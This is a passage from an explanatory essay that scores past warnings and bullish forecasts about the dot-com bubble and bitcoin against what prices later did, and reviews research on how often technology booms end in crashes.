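On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a long speech on the history of central banking how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had raised asset values too far, but he didn't say that it had (Greenspan, 1996, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*). Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On* credits the phrase to the economist Robert Shiller, who had briefed the Federal Reserve two days before the speech, but Shiller has written that the words were probably Greenspan's own.

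Lawrence Lindsey, another Federal Reserve governor, was blunter in private and argued in meetings in 1996 that the market was a dangerous bubble, according to Central Banking's *Minutes from 1996 Fed meetings bear out*.

If Greenspan's question counts as a warning, how accurate it was depends on the index used. The Nasdaq Composite covers shares on the exchange that most technology companies used, and the S&P 500 covers large American companies across industries. The index values are closing values.

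| | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | 1,300 | 744 |
| Peak, March 2000 | 5,049 | 1,527 |
| Low, 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | 777 |
| Rise from the speech to the peak | 288% | 105% |
| Fall needed to return to the 1996 level | 74% | 51% |
| Actual fall from the peak | 78% | 49% |
| Change from December 1996 to October 2002 | −14% | +4% |

Greenspan's question passes both the bust test and the warning-day test on the Nasdaq, but narrowly fails both on the S&P 500. The Nasdaq is the better index for a technology boom, but the S&P 500 better fits his question, which was about asset prices in general. The S&P 500 did fall below its 1996 level in March 2009, after a housing crash unrelated to the internet.

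An investor who held the S&P 500 from the day of Greenspan's speech to the 2002 low gained about 16%, including about 90 points of dividends. Short-term government debt would have returned over 25% in the same period, so a person who sold everything after the speech and bought that debt was slightly ahead at the low. But that person missed the rise before it, when American shares returned 114% between the speech and the peak, including dividends, as Elfenbein (2014) calculates in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*.

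Greenspan became less worried about high share prices later in the boom. He had been quicker than most economists, including Krugman, to think that computers were raising productivity, which gave him a reason to accept higher prices.

### Bears who liked the internet

Shiller measured share prices against the average of the previous ten years' earnings, adjusted for inflation, because one year's profits can be misleading. The ratio was about 28 at the end of 1996, not far below its 1929 peak of about 33, and it reached 44 around the end of 1999. In a July 1996 paper, he used this approach to forecast that large American shares would lose nearly 40% of their value after inflation over the next ten years. They rose by about half. His book *Irrational Exuberance*, which made him famous, appeared in March 2000, the month of the peak, so his forecasting looks much better judged from the book than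 from the 1996 paper.

Dean Baker, a left-wing economist in Washington, argued that official forecasts were inconsistent. From 1997 he criticised plans to invest Social Security, the state pension, in shares on the assumption that they would earn 7% a year after inflation. His reasoning, in simplified numbers, was that if companies pay out 60% of their earnings and shares cost 25 times earnings, investors receive 2.4% a year in cash. If profits grow with the economy, at a forecast 1.5% to 2%, the total return is about 4%. Shares could earn 7% only if prices rose faster than profits for decades. Both Baker and Shiller were later among Bezemer's twelve analysts who foresaw the housing crisis.

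In speeches that Fortune condensed in November 1999, Warren Buffett, head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, noted that cars and aircraft had transformed America, yet most car makers had disappeared and airlines, taken together, had earned their owners nothing. His best guess was that shares would return about 6% a year over the next seventeen years, while a survey he cited had found that even investors with over twenty years' experience expected about 13%. The actual return was a little under 5%.

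The journalist Jason Zweig made the most specific forecast in a May 1999 column for Money magazine, reprinted in his *From the Archives*. He had "no doubt" that the internet would be a great growth industry, but he would not be surprised if most internet shares lost at least 90%. Yahoo was selling at 149 times its yearly sales, while the average company sold at two times. He compared internet companies with the early American turnpikes, which halved travel times between most cities, though only six of New England's 230 turnpike companies earned their shareholders a positive long-term return.

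The Nasdaq stood at about 2,500 when the column appeared in May 1999, and Zweig was receiving dozens of abusive emails a day at the time. The index doubled in the next ten months, then fell to less than half its May 1999 level. Internet shares fell about 90% from their peak. Zweig himself chose this column as one that had held up well, so it may not reflect his overall record.

On 20 March 2000 the financial weekly Barron's published one of the most famous warnings, a survey that compared the cash of 207 internet companies with the rate at which they were spending it. According to the survey, at least 51 would run out of cash within twelve months. It appeared ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, so it fails the rule on timing, although an investor who acted on it still avoided most of the losses. The online toy shop eToys shows how little business some internet companies did. According to Goldfarb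 and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, investors once valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which took in as much in a day as eToys did in the whole of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001 with its shares at nine cents.

### What it cost to be early

Fund managers who avoided expensive shares had to explain to their clients every quarter why other people were getting richer.

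From the mid-1990s, Tony Dye of the London firm Phillips & Drew thought British shares were overpriced, and he moved billions of pounds of pension money into cash. Newspapers called him Dr Doom. The FTSE 100 index of large British companies rose from about 3,700 at the end of 1995 to 6,930 at the end of 1999. Phillips & Drew lost many clients, and Dye left in early 2000, weeks before technology shares peaked. The index fell to 3,287 in March 2003, so his warning passes both tests. But someone who had held shares since 1995 and collected the dividends had still made money.

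Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the Boston firm GMO, wrote in 2021 that he had sold American shares in late 1997, when they passed their 1929 valuation. The firm lost half of its asset allocation business before the crash, then more than made up its losses. His account is a recollection, but GMO's forecasts from the end of 1999 are on record. The firm predicted that large American shares would return about 2% a year less than inflation over the next decade. They returned more than 3% a year less.

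Julian Robertson ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds. He told his investors that he refused to touch internet companies, and they withdrew billions of dollars by the end of 1999, according to Euro2day's *Tiger Cub funds hit in tech-led stock slide*. Tiger's troubles also included heavy losses on the Japanese yen and on an airline. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, and he wrote in his final letter that the internet was changing the world.

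Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested whether well-informed investors sell overpriced shares and so bring prices down, as economists had often assumed. They collected the quarterly share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers for 1998–2000 from reports that large investors must file with the American regulator. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

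The hedge funds were buying technology shares, which made up 31% of their holdings in March 2000, against 21% of the whole market. The reported holdings leave out short selling, so Brunnermeier and Nagel looked at how closely the funds' returns followed technology shares, and found that the funds were not offsetting their purchases with hidden bets against the sector. Even specialist short sellers did not focus their bets on technology until the second half of 1999.

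The dot-com bears had good reason to be cautious about betting against technology shares, which nearly doubled between September 1999 and February 2000. Anyone who bet against them in September would have lost almost as much as the original bet within five months.

The funds also seem to have invested skilfully in technology shares. On average, their stake in a technology company was largest one quarter before its shares peaked, and had fallen by about 25% by the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, though luck could explain some of this because the data cover only twelve quarters. They had no such advantage in other kinds of shares.

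Tiger and Soros Fund Management both held few technology shares at the end of 1998. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for Soros, later said the firm had called the bursting of the bubble too early, in the spring of 1999. In the third quarter Soros raised technology shares from less than 20% of its holdings to about 60%, and investors added money. Tiger instead sold nearly all of its technology shares, and investors withdrew about a quarter of the assets of its Jaguar fund in the last three months of the year. Soros lost money when prices fell, and Druckenmiller left in April 2000, but the firm survived.

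A single pair of firms can't establish a rule, but it does show that a manager's public position may be a poor guide to belief, since someone can expect a crash and still buy. Buffett was safer than Robertson because Berkshire's shareholders could sell their shares to others but couldn't withdraw the company's capital. Berkshire's share price halved between mid-1998 and March 2000, and Buffett kept his investments.

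### The bulls

In December 1998 Henry Blodget, an analyst at CIBC Oppenheimer, predicted that Amazon's shares would rise from about $240 to $400 within a year. They reached $400 in about three weeks. Adjusted for two later share splits, his target was about $67. Although Amazon was the sector's great success, its shares fell to about $6 in 2001 and did not pass their 1999 peak until October 2009, almost ten years later.

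Blodget's other recommendations are hard to score as forecasts. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Blodget had disparaged companies that his new employer, Merrill Lynch, was recommending to the public. In 2003 he settled with regulators without admitting or denying the charges, paying $4 million and accepting a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley, the most famous internet enthusiast on Wall Street, forecast in early 1996 that about 150 million people would use the web by 2000. Her forecast was far too low, as there were more than 350 million internet users by the end of 2000. But she was wrong about the shares, and kept positive ratings on Amazon, Yahoo and Priceline while they lost more than 80% of their value.

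George Gilder, who wrote a newsletter on technology shares, predicted in 1990 that networked computers would replace television, and he later expected people to carry them as phones. He was right about the smartphone, which Stoll had ruled out. He also thought that cheap, abundant bandwidth would enrich its suppliers, and he recommended Global Crossing. But the abundance made bandwidth so cheap that many suppliers failed.

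James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued in their 1999 book *Dow 36,000* that the Dow, then a little over 10,000, should be more than three times as high and would probably get there within about five years. They reasoned that shares held for decades are no riskier than government bonds, so investors should not demand a higher return from them. In the dividend formula from the 1929 debate, a share whose $1 annual dividend grows by 5% a year is worth $26.25 if investors require a 9% return, and $105 if they require 6%. If the dividend grows by only 4%, the $105 falls to $52. The Dow dropped below 7,300 in October 2002 and first closed above 36,000 in November 2021.

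Some professional investors made much more extreme forecasts. In mid-1999, Alexander Cheung of the Monument Internet Fund predicted average gains of 35% a year for twenty years, which would have turned $1,000 into about $400,000.

### The scores

| Who | When | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | 1995 | Mostly wrong | No claim about shares | Not applicable |
| Metcalfe | December 1995 | Wrong | No claim about shares | Not applicable |
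| Krugman | June 1998 | Mostly wrong | No claim about shares | Not applicable |
| Coffman and Odlyzko | October 1998 | Right | No forecast | 17 months before the peak |
| Greenspan | December 1996 | Right on productivity | Asked a question, made no forecast | More than three years before |
| Shiller | 1996–2000 | No clear forecast | Right on the bust, wrong on his ten-year forecast | More than three years before, measured from his first warning |
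| Baker | From 1997 | No claim | Right | Two to three years before |
| Dye | From the mid-1990s | No claim | Right on direction | At least four years before |
| Grantham | Late 1997, by his own account | No claim | Right | More than two years before |
| Zweig | May 1999 | Right | Right, including the size of the fall | Ten months before |
| Robertson | 1999 | Right | Right | Up to a year before |
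| Buffett | November 1999 | Right | Nearly right, slightly too optimistic | Four months before |
| Barron's | March 2000 | No claim | Right | Ten days after |
| Blodget | December 1998 | Right on Amazon | Right for a year, then wrong | Not applicable |
| Meeker | From 1996 | Right, but too low on users | Wrong | Not applicable |
| Gilder | From 1990 | Right | Wrong | Not applicable |
| Glassman and Hassett | 1999 | No claim | Wrong | Target reached about 17 years late |

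The short lead times make Buffett's and Robertson's timing look slightly better than it was, because both had largely avoided technology shares for years before making these statements. Zweig's result is the clearest among the bears.

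## Have the critics of cryptocurrency been right?

Critics said that people would not use bitcoin as everyday money, and few people do. But most of the published predictions of its death date from years when it cost less than half its December 2026 price. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the internet, whose doubters underestimated its usefulness, while critics of internet shares were mostly right about them as investments. Critics of cryptocurrency did better on the coins and companies that grew up around bitcoin, many of which have collapsed.

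### What promoters wanted to replace

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset that does not need a bank to keep track of who owns it. Thousands of computers hold copies of a shared record of transactions, the blockchain, and check one another's work. An inventor using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, in January 2009. "Miners" use computing power to add transactions to the record, and earn new bitcoins and fees for doing so. Bitcoin's rules cap the supply at 21 million coins.

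A token is an asset issued on an existing blockchain, such as a stake in a project or a digital picture. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Most issuers back their stablecoins with dollars and short-term government debt.

Nakamoto's founding paper proposed electronic cash that people could send each other "without going through a financial institution". In *Ranking Member Brown Opening Statement*, delivered at a Senate hearing, Brown (2018) recalled promises of faster, easier and cheaper payments and less reliance on risky banks. Enthusiasts later added that bitcoin would replace gold as a place to keep savings.

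### What the critics argued

Paul Krugman published a blog post titled "Bitcoin Is Evil" in December 2013, though he later suggested that the headline was a joke, according to Business Insider's *Tech People Are Passing Around This Paul Krugman Internet Quote*. He argued that money has to be both a medium of exchange and a reasonably stable store of value, and he saw no reason for bitcoin's value to be stable. Alpha Architect (2013) replied that gold owes its value to its scarcity and its ability to work as money, not to its use in jewellery. That objection is fair, although gold's reputation developed over thousands of years.

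Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, called bitcoin "a fraud" on 12 September 2017 and expected governments to crack down on it. On the same day he said that it could reach $100,000 before it collapsed (Fortune, 2017). Bitcoin cost $4,140 at the time, so his forecast allowed for a 24-fold rise and would be hard to prove wrong.

Warren Buffett called bitcoin "probably rat poison squared" in May 2018 and argued that an asset that produces nothing can only reward its owner if the next buyer is even more excited (Fortune, 2018). Fortune (2025) described him as having somewhat reversed his stance because his company had invested in Nu Holdings, a Brazilian bank with links to crypto. But a bank earns profits, so owning its shares is consistent with his argument.

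Nouriel Roubini, who had warned about American house prices in 2005, testified to the Senate Banking Committee in October 2018. He called cryptocurrencies the mother of all scams and bubbles, and said their independence from powerful middlemen was a myth because most trading happened on a few centralised exchanges. Senator Sherrod Brown similarly complained about the "alarming number of scams", according to SIFMA's summary, *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on Cryptocurrencies and Blockchain*.

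On the podcast Capitalisn't in January 2025, Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate known for the theory that market prices reflect what people know, put the probability that bitcoin would be worth nothing within ten years at "close to one". He added that the timing was very uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with a probability near 100%. ProMarket also quotes him as hoping that bitcoin will fail, because otherwise economists will have to "start all over with monetary theory".

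### Taleb's argument for zero

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, made the most ambitious case. Taleb (2021), in *Bitcoin, Currencies, and Fragility*, argues that bitcoin is worth exactly zero:

1. A share that pays no dividend can still be valuable, because the company may pay one later or sell its assets. Bitcoin has no earnings and no assets to sell.
2. Its value today therefore depends entirely on what somebody will pay for it in future.
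3. Bitcoin needs miners and public interest for ever. If it has any chance each year of becoming permanently worthless, that will happen eventually.
4. Investors who know this will not pay for it just before the end, so nobody should pay for it the year before that, and so on back to today.

If investors require a yearly return of *r* and the yearly chance of ruin is *π*, bitcoin's price must grow by a factor of (1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) in every year it survives. With *r* at 5% and *π* at 2%, that is about 7% a year, which doubles the price every ten years. If that growth continued, bitcoin would eventually be worth more than everything else in the economy combined.

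The argument works only for an asset that gives its owners no benefit while they hold it. Taleb exempts jewellery and collectibles because people enjoy having them. But some people may also benefit from holding bitcoin, for example because they can take it out of a country that freezes bank accounts. In Fama's interview, the economist Luigi Zingales suggested that an oligarch with money to hide might find it attractive, and Fama accepted the point.

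If the service is worth *c* a year to all holders together, bitcoin is worth roughly *c* / (*r* + *π*), where *r* is the discount rate and *π* is the yearly risk of ruin. To take invented figures, if *c* is $10 billion and *r* and *π* are both 5%, bitcoin is worth $100 billion, or about $5,000 a coin. The risk of ruin lowers the value but doesn't remove it. At the same rates, a price of $60,000 would require a service worth about $120 billion a year.

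Taleb's conclusion has no date, so it can't be scored as a price forecast. His observations about payments are easier to check. He argued that a shop could fix the price of a beer in bitcoin only if its suppliers and staff also accepted fixed amounts of bitcoin, and they would need the same from others. Few people will agree to that while bitcoin's annualised volatility is 60% to 100%. In 2021 the only possible example he could find of a price fixed in bitcoin was permanent residence in El Salvador, at three coins.

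### Prices after the warnings

Bitcoin has had five busts. It fell about 94% in 2011, 85% in 2014–15, 84% in 2018 and 77% in 2022, according to Newhedge's *Bitcoin Is Dead*. *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) reports that it cost $59,713 on 2 December 2026, 53% below its October 2025 record of $126,080.

Busts have been so frequent that anyone who warned about bitcoin before October 2025 passes the bust test, which makes the test useless here. All the warnings in the table also pass the warning-day test, so the table includes the last year in which a buyer could have paid the warning-day price or less.

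| Warning | Price that day | Lowest price since | Last year it was that cheap | December 2026 price compared with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman, December 2013 | $747 | $172 | 2016 | 80 times |
| Dimon, September 2017 | $4,140 | Just under $3,000 | 2020 | 14 times |
| Krugman, December 2017 | $19,343 | $3,164 | 2023 | 3.1 times |
| Buffett, May 2018 | $9,827 | $3,164 | 2020 | 6.1 times |
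| Roubini, October 2018 | About $6,300 | $3,164 | 2020 | 9.5 times |
| Taleb, June 2021 | About $35,000 | About $16,000 | 2023 | 1.7 times |
| Fama, January 2025 | About $105,000 | $59,604 or less | 2026 | 0.6 times |

The 2015 and 2018 lows come from Fortune (2021), and the price on the day of Dimon's warning comes from Business Insider's *Bitcoin slides after Jamie Dimon bashes the cryptocurrency*.

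Dimon passed the warning-day test almost immediately. The price dropped below $3,000 three days after his remarks, as Chinese authorities cracked down on cryptocurrencies, according to *Bitcoin Fans Are Firing Away at Jamie Dimon* (Shen, 2017). Three months later it was above $19,000. An article in November 2018 gave Dimon and Buffett "the last laugh", although bitcoin then cost $4,574, still 10% more than on the day Dimon called it a fraud.

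Krugman's second warning had the best timing. On 16 December 2017, within a day or two of that year's peak, he called bitcoin a more obvious bubble than housing. People who bought that day waited three years to get their money back. In 2022, after another boom, the price again fell below what they had paid.

The most specific critic was Mark T. Williams of Boston University, who predicted on 17 December 2013 that bitcoin would fall from $684 to $10 by mid-2014. Bitcoin was still above $600 in mid-2014 and reached its low of $172 in January 2015. Williams correctly predicted a fall but overestimated its size, whereas Babson had underestimated the fall he correctly predicted in 1929.

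### Lists of bitcoin obituaries

Defenders often answer the critics with a list of failed predictions. Bitcoin Deaths' *Bitcoin Is Dead* counted 482 declarations of bitcoin's death by 9 November 2026, and calculated that a person who had invested $100 each time would have about $78 million. Most of that sum comes from the first purchase, in October 2010, when bitcoin cost $0.11 and $100 bought 909 coins, which were worth $68 million when the calculation was made. The other 481 purchases produced about $10 million, mostly from the few made in 2011.

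Bitcoin Deaths' *The Timeline* also counts some statements that are not obituaries, including a Morgan Stanley strategist's advice to take profits and an executive's preference for Ethereum, a rival cryptocurrency. In March 2018 the economist Kenneth Rogoff said that bitcoin was more likely to cost $100 than $100,000 in ten years. In August 2025, with the price above $100,000, he wrote that he had been far too optimistic about American regulation, and the list counts this admission as another obituary.

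A handful of people made many of the recorded declarations that Bitcoin was dead. Bitcoin Deaths' *How Many Times Has Bitcoin Died?* attributes 26 to Peter Schiff. A rival list counted 124 declarations in 2017 and 45 in 2021, as FXStreet (2021) reported, while Bitcoin Deaths lists 93 and 39 for those years.

Lists of people who wrongly predicted Bitcoin's death make doubts about cryptocurrency look more foolish than they were, because nobody keeps similar lists for the coins that did die. Taleb put the number of cryptocurrencies at about 10,000 in 2021, and most have since lost nearly all their value.

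Declarations of Bitcoin's death were most common in 2017, when the price rose nearly fourteenfold, while the crash year of 2022 had only 27. These yearly counts do not support Newhedge's suggestion that the declarations cluster near the bottom of the market. Critics seem to have spoken up mostly when prices were soaring, which is when a warning is most useful. All 34 declarations from 2025 came when the price was higher than in December 2026, so the price has so far moved in the latest critics' favor.

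### Terra, FTX and digital collectibles

TerraUSD was a stablecoin that was not backed by dollars. Its designers promised that anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a companion coin. Suppose all Luna is worth $20 billion, and holders exchange $10 billion of TerraUSD and sell the Luna they receive. Luna's price falls, so the system has to create more Luna for each additional TerraUSD exchanged, which pushes the price down further.

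Ryan Clements, a law professor at the University of Calgary, explained this weakness in a 2021 article, "Built to Fail". In March 2022 a trader known as Algod bet Terra's founder, Do Kwon, $1 million that Luna would trade below $88 a year later. Luna peaked at about $119 in April, and both coins collapsed in May, destroying roughly $40 billion. Algod's bet had a price and a deadline, and it passes both tests. He made it three weeks before the peak.

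Critics have a weaker claim to having predicted the collapse of FTX, an exchange that failed in November 2022 after misusing billions of dollars of its customers' money. Roubini had warned about centralised exchanges in general, and Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, had already gone bankrupt in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, some 7% of the supply at the time. But the best-known critics focused on predicting that bitcoin would go to zero, and few named FTX.

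The artist Beeple criticized the digital collectibles boom while profiting from it. In March 2021 he sold a token linked to a digital collage for $69 million. He told interviewers that the market was a bubble, and he converted the cryptocurrency he received into dollars. Weekly trading in such tokens fell by 97% between January and September 2022. Beeple spoke against his own interest, as the managers of Canadian Marconi did in the 1920s.

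### The bulls' forecasts

Bitcoin's enthusiasts liked round numbers and deadlines, which makes them easy to score.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Draper, investor, September 2014 | $10,000 within three years | Reached about two months late |
| John McAfee, software entrepreneur, November 2017 | $1 million by the end of 2020 | About $29,000 |
| Draper, April 2018 | $250,000 by the end of 2022 | About $16,600 |
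| PlanB, anonymous analyst, June 2021 | Above $135,000 in December 2021, as a worst case | About $47,000 at the end of the month |
| Cathie Wood, fund manager, September 2021 | $500,000 within five years | Never above $126,080 |
| Bernstein, research firm, October 2026 | $125,000 by December 2026 | $59,713 on 2 December |

Five of the six forecasts, all but Bernstein's, were right that the price would be higher at the deadline, but only Draper's first came close to the right figure. Bernstein's forecast of $125,000 implied a gain of 45% when *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December* (Daodu, 2026) reported it, which means Bitcoin was then at about $86,000. Bitcoin lost 31% over the next two months, and it would have to more than double before the new year for Bernstein to be right.

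Forecasts of everyday use did no better. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, said in 2018 that bitcoin would become the world's single currency, probably within ten years. The ten years end in 2028, but in April 2025 he warned that bitcoin would fail if people did not use it for everyday payments.

### Who uses cryptocurrency, and for what

El Salvador ran the largest test of bitcoin as money. In September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and it gave $30 in bitcoin to citizens who downloaded an official app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and found that bitcoin was not widely used, and that its users were mainly young, educated men with bank accounts.

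El Salvador's government had hoped that people abroad would use bitcoin to send money home more cheaply, but cryptocurrency wallets have carried only about 1% of these remittances. In January 2025, after a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the legislature stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin.

Stablecoins have done much better. Their total value passed $300 billion in October 2025, and people in countries with high inflation use them to hold dollars and send money abroad. But the headline transaction figures are misleading. Visa found that only about $149 billion of the $2.2 trillion transferred in April 2024 looked like ordinary use. Most of the rest came from automated trading and large firms moving their own coins.

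Stablecoins deliver some of the cheap, fast payments that cryptocurrency promised early on, but only by relying on an issuer, on banks and on the dollar. In November 2025 Wood lowered her bitcoin forecast for 2030 because stablecoins were taking over a role she had expected bitcoin to play. Roubini was therefore too sweeping in dismissing blockchains in general, while Krugman's narrower doubt about bitcoin as money has held up.

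Financial institutions have adopted bitcoin as an investment. In January 2024, American regulators approved spot bitcoin ETFs, which are funds that hold bitcoin and trade like shares. But this demand can reverse quickly. Belov reports that investors withdrew about $6.2 billion from these funds in November 2026, enough to buy nearly eight months of newly mined coins at current prices.

### The defenders' reply

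Peter Van Valkenburgh, of the cryptocurrency research group Coin Center, testified beside Roubini. He conceded that bitcoin was not accepted everywhere and was not always a stable store of value, but he said that email had not been perfect at first either, and that a payment network with no company in charge was a remarkable achievement simply because it worked (Senate Banking Committee, *Exploring the Opportunities and Challenges Surrounding the Cryptocurrency and Blockchain Ecosystem*, 2020).

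Bitcoin has continued to work. Newhedge points out that Mt. Gox and FTX failed as businesses while the network went on processing transactions. The network's survival did not protect FTX's customers from the exchange's collapse. When China banned mining in 2021, the network's computing power fell by more than half, then recovered within months as miners moved abroad. Dimon was right that governments would act, but he underestimated how hard bitcoin would be to shut down.

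The comparison with email also has some merit, since factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors. But the use of electricity kept growing during that delay, whereas people who wanted digital money have mostly chosen stablecoins over bitcoin.

Defenders also point to critics who changed their minds. Chicago Booth lists the investor Ray Dalio, Larry Fink of the fund manager BlackRock, and Donald Trump. This is weak evidence, because BlackRock now sells a bitcoin fund and Trump launched his own cryptocurrency.

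Bitcoin's price is a better argument for the defenders. Blockworks' *‘Rat poison squared’* notes that Berkshire Hathaway's shares tripled in the seven years after Buffett's remark but bitcoin did far better, although it admits that the comparison makes little sense. Even after the latest crash, bitcoin costs six times as much as it did on the day of the remark.

Disappointing use is a poor predictor of bitcoin's price, perhaps because bitcoin cannot go bankrupt. Internet companies without customers ran out of cash, and railways that earned too little could not pay their lenders. Bitcoin has no debts, employees or rent, so it can survive for as long as some people want to own it, even if almost nobody spends it. As Buffett argued, early holders made their profits from later buyers and not from anything bitcoin earned. How well holders do as a group therefore depends on whether new buyers keep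 arriving.

### The scores

| Who | When | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman | 2013 and 2017 | Right on everyday money | Right for three years after the 2017 warning | Four years before the 2017 peak, then almost on it |
| Dimon | September 2017 | Wrong that governments would stop it | Wrong so far | Three months before the peak |
| Buffett | May 2018 | No claim | Wrong so far | Five months after |
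| Roubini | October 2018 | Right on bitcoin payments, too sweeping on blockchains | Right on most tokens, wrong so far on bitcoin | Ten months after |
| Clements | 2021 | Right on TerraUSD | Right | Months before |
| Beeple | March 2021 | No claim | Right on collectibles | About ten months before |
| Taleb | June 2021 | Right on payments | No dated forecast | Five months before the 2021 peak |
| Algod | March 2022 | No claim | Right on Luna | Three weeks before |
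| Fama | January 2025 | Right so far on payments | Open until 2035 | Nine months before the 2025 peak |
| Draper | 2014 and 2018 | No claim | Nearly right, then wrong | Two months late, then missed |
| McAfee, PlanB, Wood and Bernstein | 2017–26 | No claim | Wrong on the price | Missed their deadlines, or about to |

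## How often do technology booms end in a crash?

A forecaster who predicts a crash deserves credit only for beating the base rate, the share of comparable booms that crashed. If 80% of booms crash, someone who predicts a crash every time will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the companies. Researchers' estimates of the base rate range from about 10% for national stock markets to about 75% for technologies that needed heavy construction, mostly because they counted different things.

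### Industries whose shares doubled

Eugene Fama, the economist who expects bitcoin to become worthless, doubts that anyone can identify a stock market bubble in advance. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested his view on American industries between 1926 and 2014. They found 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

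By that definition, 21 of the 40 run-ups crashed, or 53%. Larger rises were more likely to end in a crash. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed 20% of the time, compared with 80% for those that had beaten it by 150 points. Outside America, 53 of 107 similar run-ups crashed.

Yet the average return over the two years after an American run-up was zero, the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost cancelled out. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise does not predict poor returns on average, although it makes a crash much more likely.

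An investor who bet against only the industries that later crashed would still have lost money at first. Shares in those industries peaked about six months after crossing the 100% threshold, having risen another 30%. American software companies crossed it in March 1999, gained another 59% in eleven months, and then lost 60%. In Germany, the dot-com peak came 23 months after shares crossed the threshold.

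The list of run-ups also includes tobacco, restaurants and coal. A rough sorting that keeps only cars, chemicals, drugs, aircraft, electrical equipment, utilities, computing, electronics and instruments leaves 16 run-ups, of which eight crashed. All eight crashes came from two booms, in the late 1920s and the late 1990s, while the other eight run-ups were spread between 1939 and 1992. The 50% crash rate for technology is therefore based on fewer independent events than the count of 16 suggests.

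The threshold for a crash matters less, because 18 of the 21 crashes were falls of at least half. Even if only those count as busts, at least 45% of the run-ups ended in one. Extending the time limit to five years could only raise that figure.

### Warning signs

Greenwood and colleagues also found that prices had usually become more volatile and risen more abruptly in run-ups that crashed than in those that did not. Companies had sold more new shares before a crash, and the shares of young companies had risen faster than those of old ones. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in America, and did so only slightly abroad.

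With only 40 cases and a long list of candidate signs, some signs were bound to look useful by luck. After a statistical correction for this, at least five still predicted returns. Volatility and sales of new shares also predicted crashes in the foreign industries. A contrarian who watched for these signs could have forecast crashes more accurately than the base rate alone would allow, even without being able to say when prices would peak.

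Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the test on American data up to 2024 and on an older set covering 1871 to 1938, and again found that average returns after a run-up were roughly flat. They also found that both a crash and another boom became more likely in industries that had doubled within a year, as one would expect if booms simply happen in volatile industries. Greenwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that past volatility could not explain all of the extra crashes, and that a further large gain became less likely after a very steep rise. The two teams defined a boom differently, and there are too few cases to rule out either interpretation.

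### Countries whose markets doubled

National stock markets crash much less often, because they spread investors' money across many industries. Goetzmann collected yearly returns for about forty markets from 1900 onwards, including some that wars and revolutions closed. He found 72 cases of a market doubling in one year. Only three of those markets, Argentina, Austria and Poland, halved the next year. After five years, 15% were below half their level at the end of the boom, and 27% had at least doubled again.

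American shares took more than a year to double in the 1920s and the 1990s, so Goetzmann also counted markets that doubled over three years. About 10% of these 460 markets had halved five years later, compared with 6% of all markets, booming or not. The risk of halving was therefore higher after a boom, but a market that had doubled was still about twice as likely to double again as to halve.

His example of a dissenter who would have been right too early comes from Genoa. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution that later became a bank, doubled in 1602. An investor who sold in 1603 would have missed twenty years of rising prices. Shares did not return to their old level until 1683.

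The American record alone contains too few booms to estimate how often they end in a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues found 65 months between 1792 and 2024 in which the market had doubled over the previous three years. Within five years, the market had lost the entire gain in ten of these cases and doubled again in seven. The three-year periods for neighbouring months overlap almost entirely, so these cases may amount to one or two events, and the researchers warn against calculating precise odds from them.

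### Starting from the technology

Choosing which technologies to study by looking at share prices misses those that never excited investors. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying only champion racehorses. Even if every champion ate a lot of oats, we can't tell whether oats make horses fast until we know what the losers ate. They therefore chose 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970 because economists had already judged them important, and looked at which had bubbles and which didn't. They later tested their theory on 30 newer technologies.

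Radio had a clear boom and bust, television and the telephone had milder ones, and insulin had none, despite its dramatic effect on sick children. Goldfarb and Kirsch were more interested in why some technologies escaped than in a single rate. They link bubbles to four conditions:

- Uncertainty about who will make money from the technology and how. When the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, it settled who would profit and left less to speculate about.
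- "Pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on the technology and whose shares the public can buy.
- A story that leads many investors to the same belief at the same time. Human flight made a better story than the plastic Bakelite, and 127 aviation companies sold shares after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic.
- Novice investors, who are more likely to believe the story.

The Brush arc lamp led to a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, where Charles Brush invented it. The comparison comes close to a controlled experiment. In Cleveland, a small circle of local businessmen funded the company and seldom traded its shares. In London, small investors could buy shares easily and had up to two weeks to pay.

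The conditions raise the odds of a bubble, but some technologies that met them had none. The fourth condition is also partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch find that novices go with bubbles, but they call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novices flooded in and a story went with it. The British railway boom would be a hard case for them, because inexperienced investors supplied so little of its capital.

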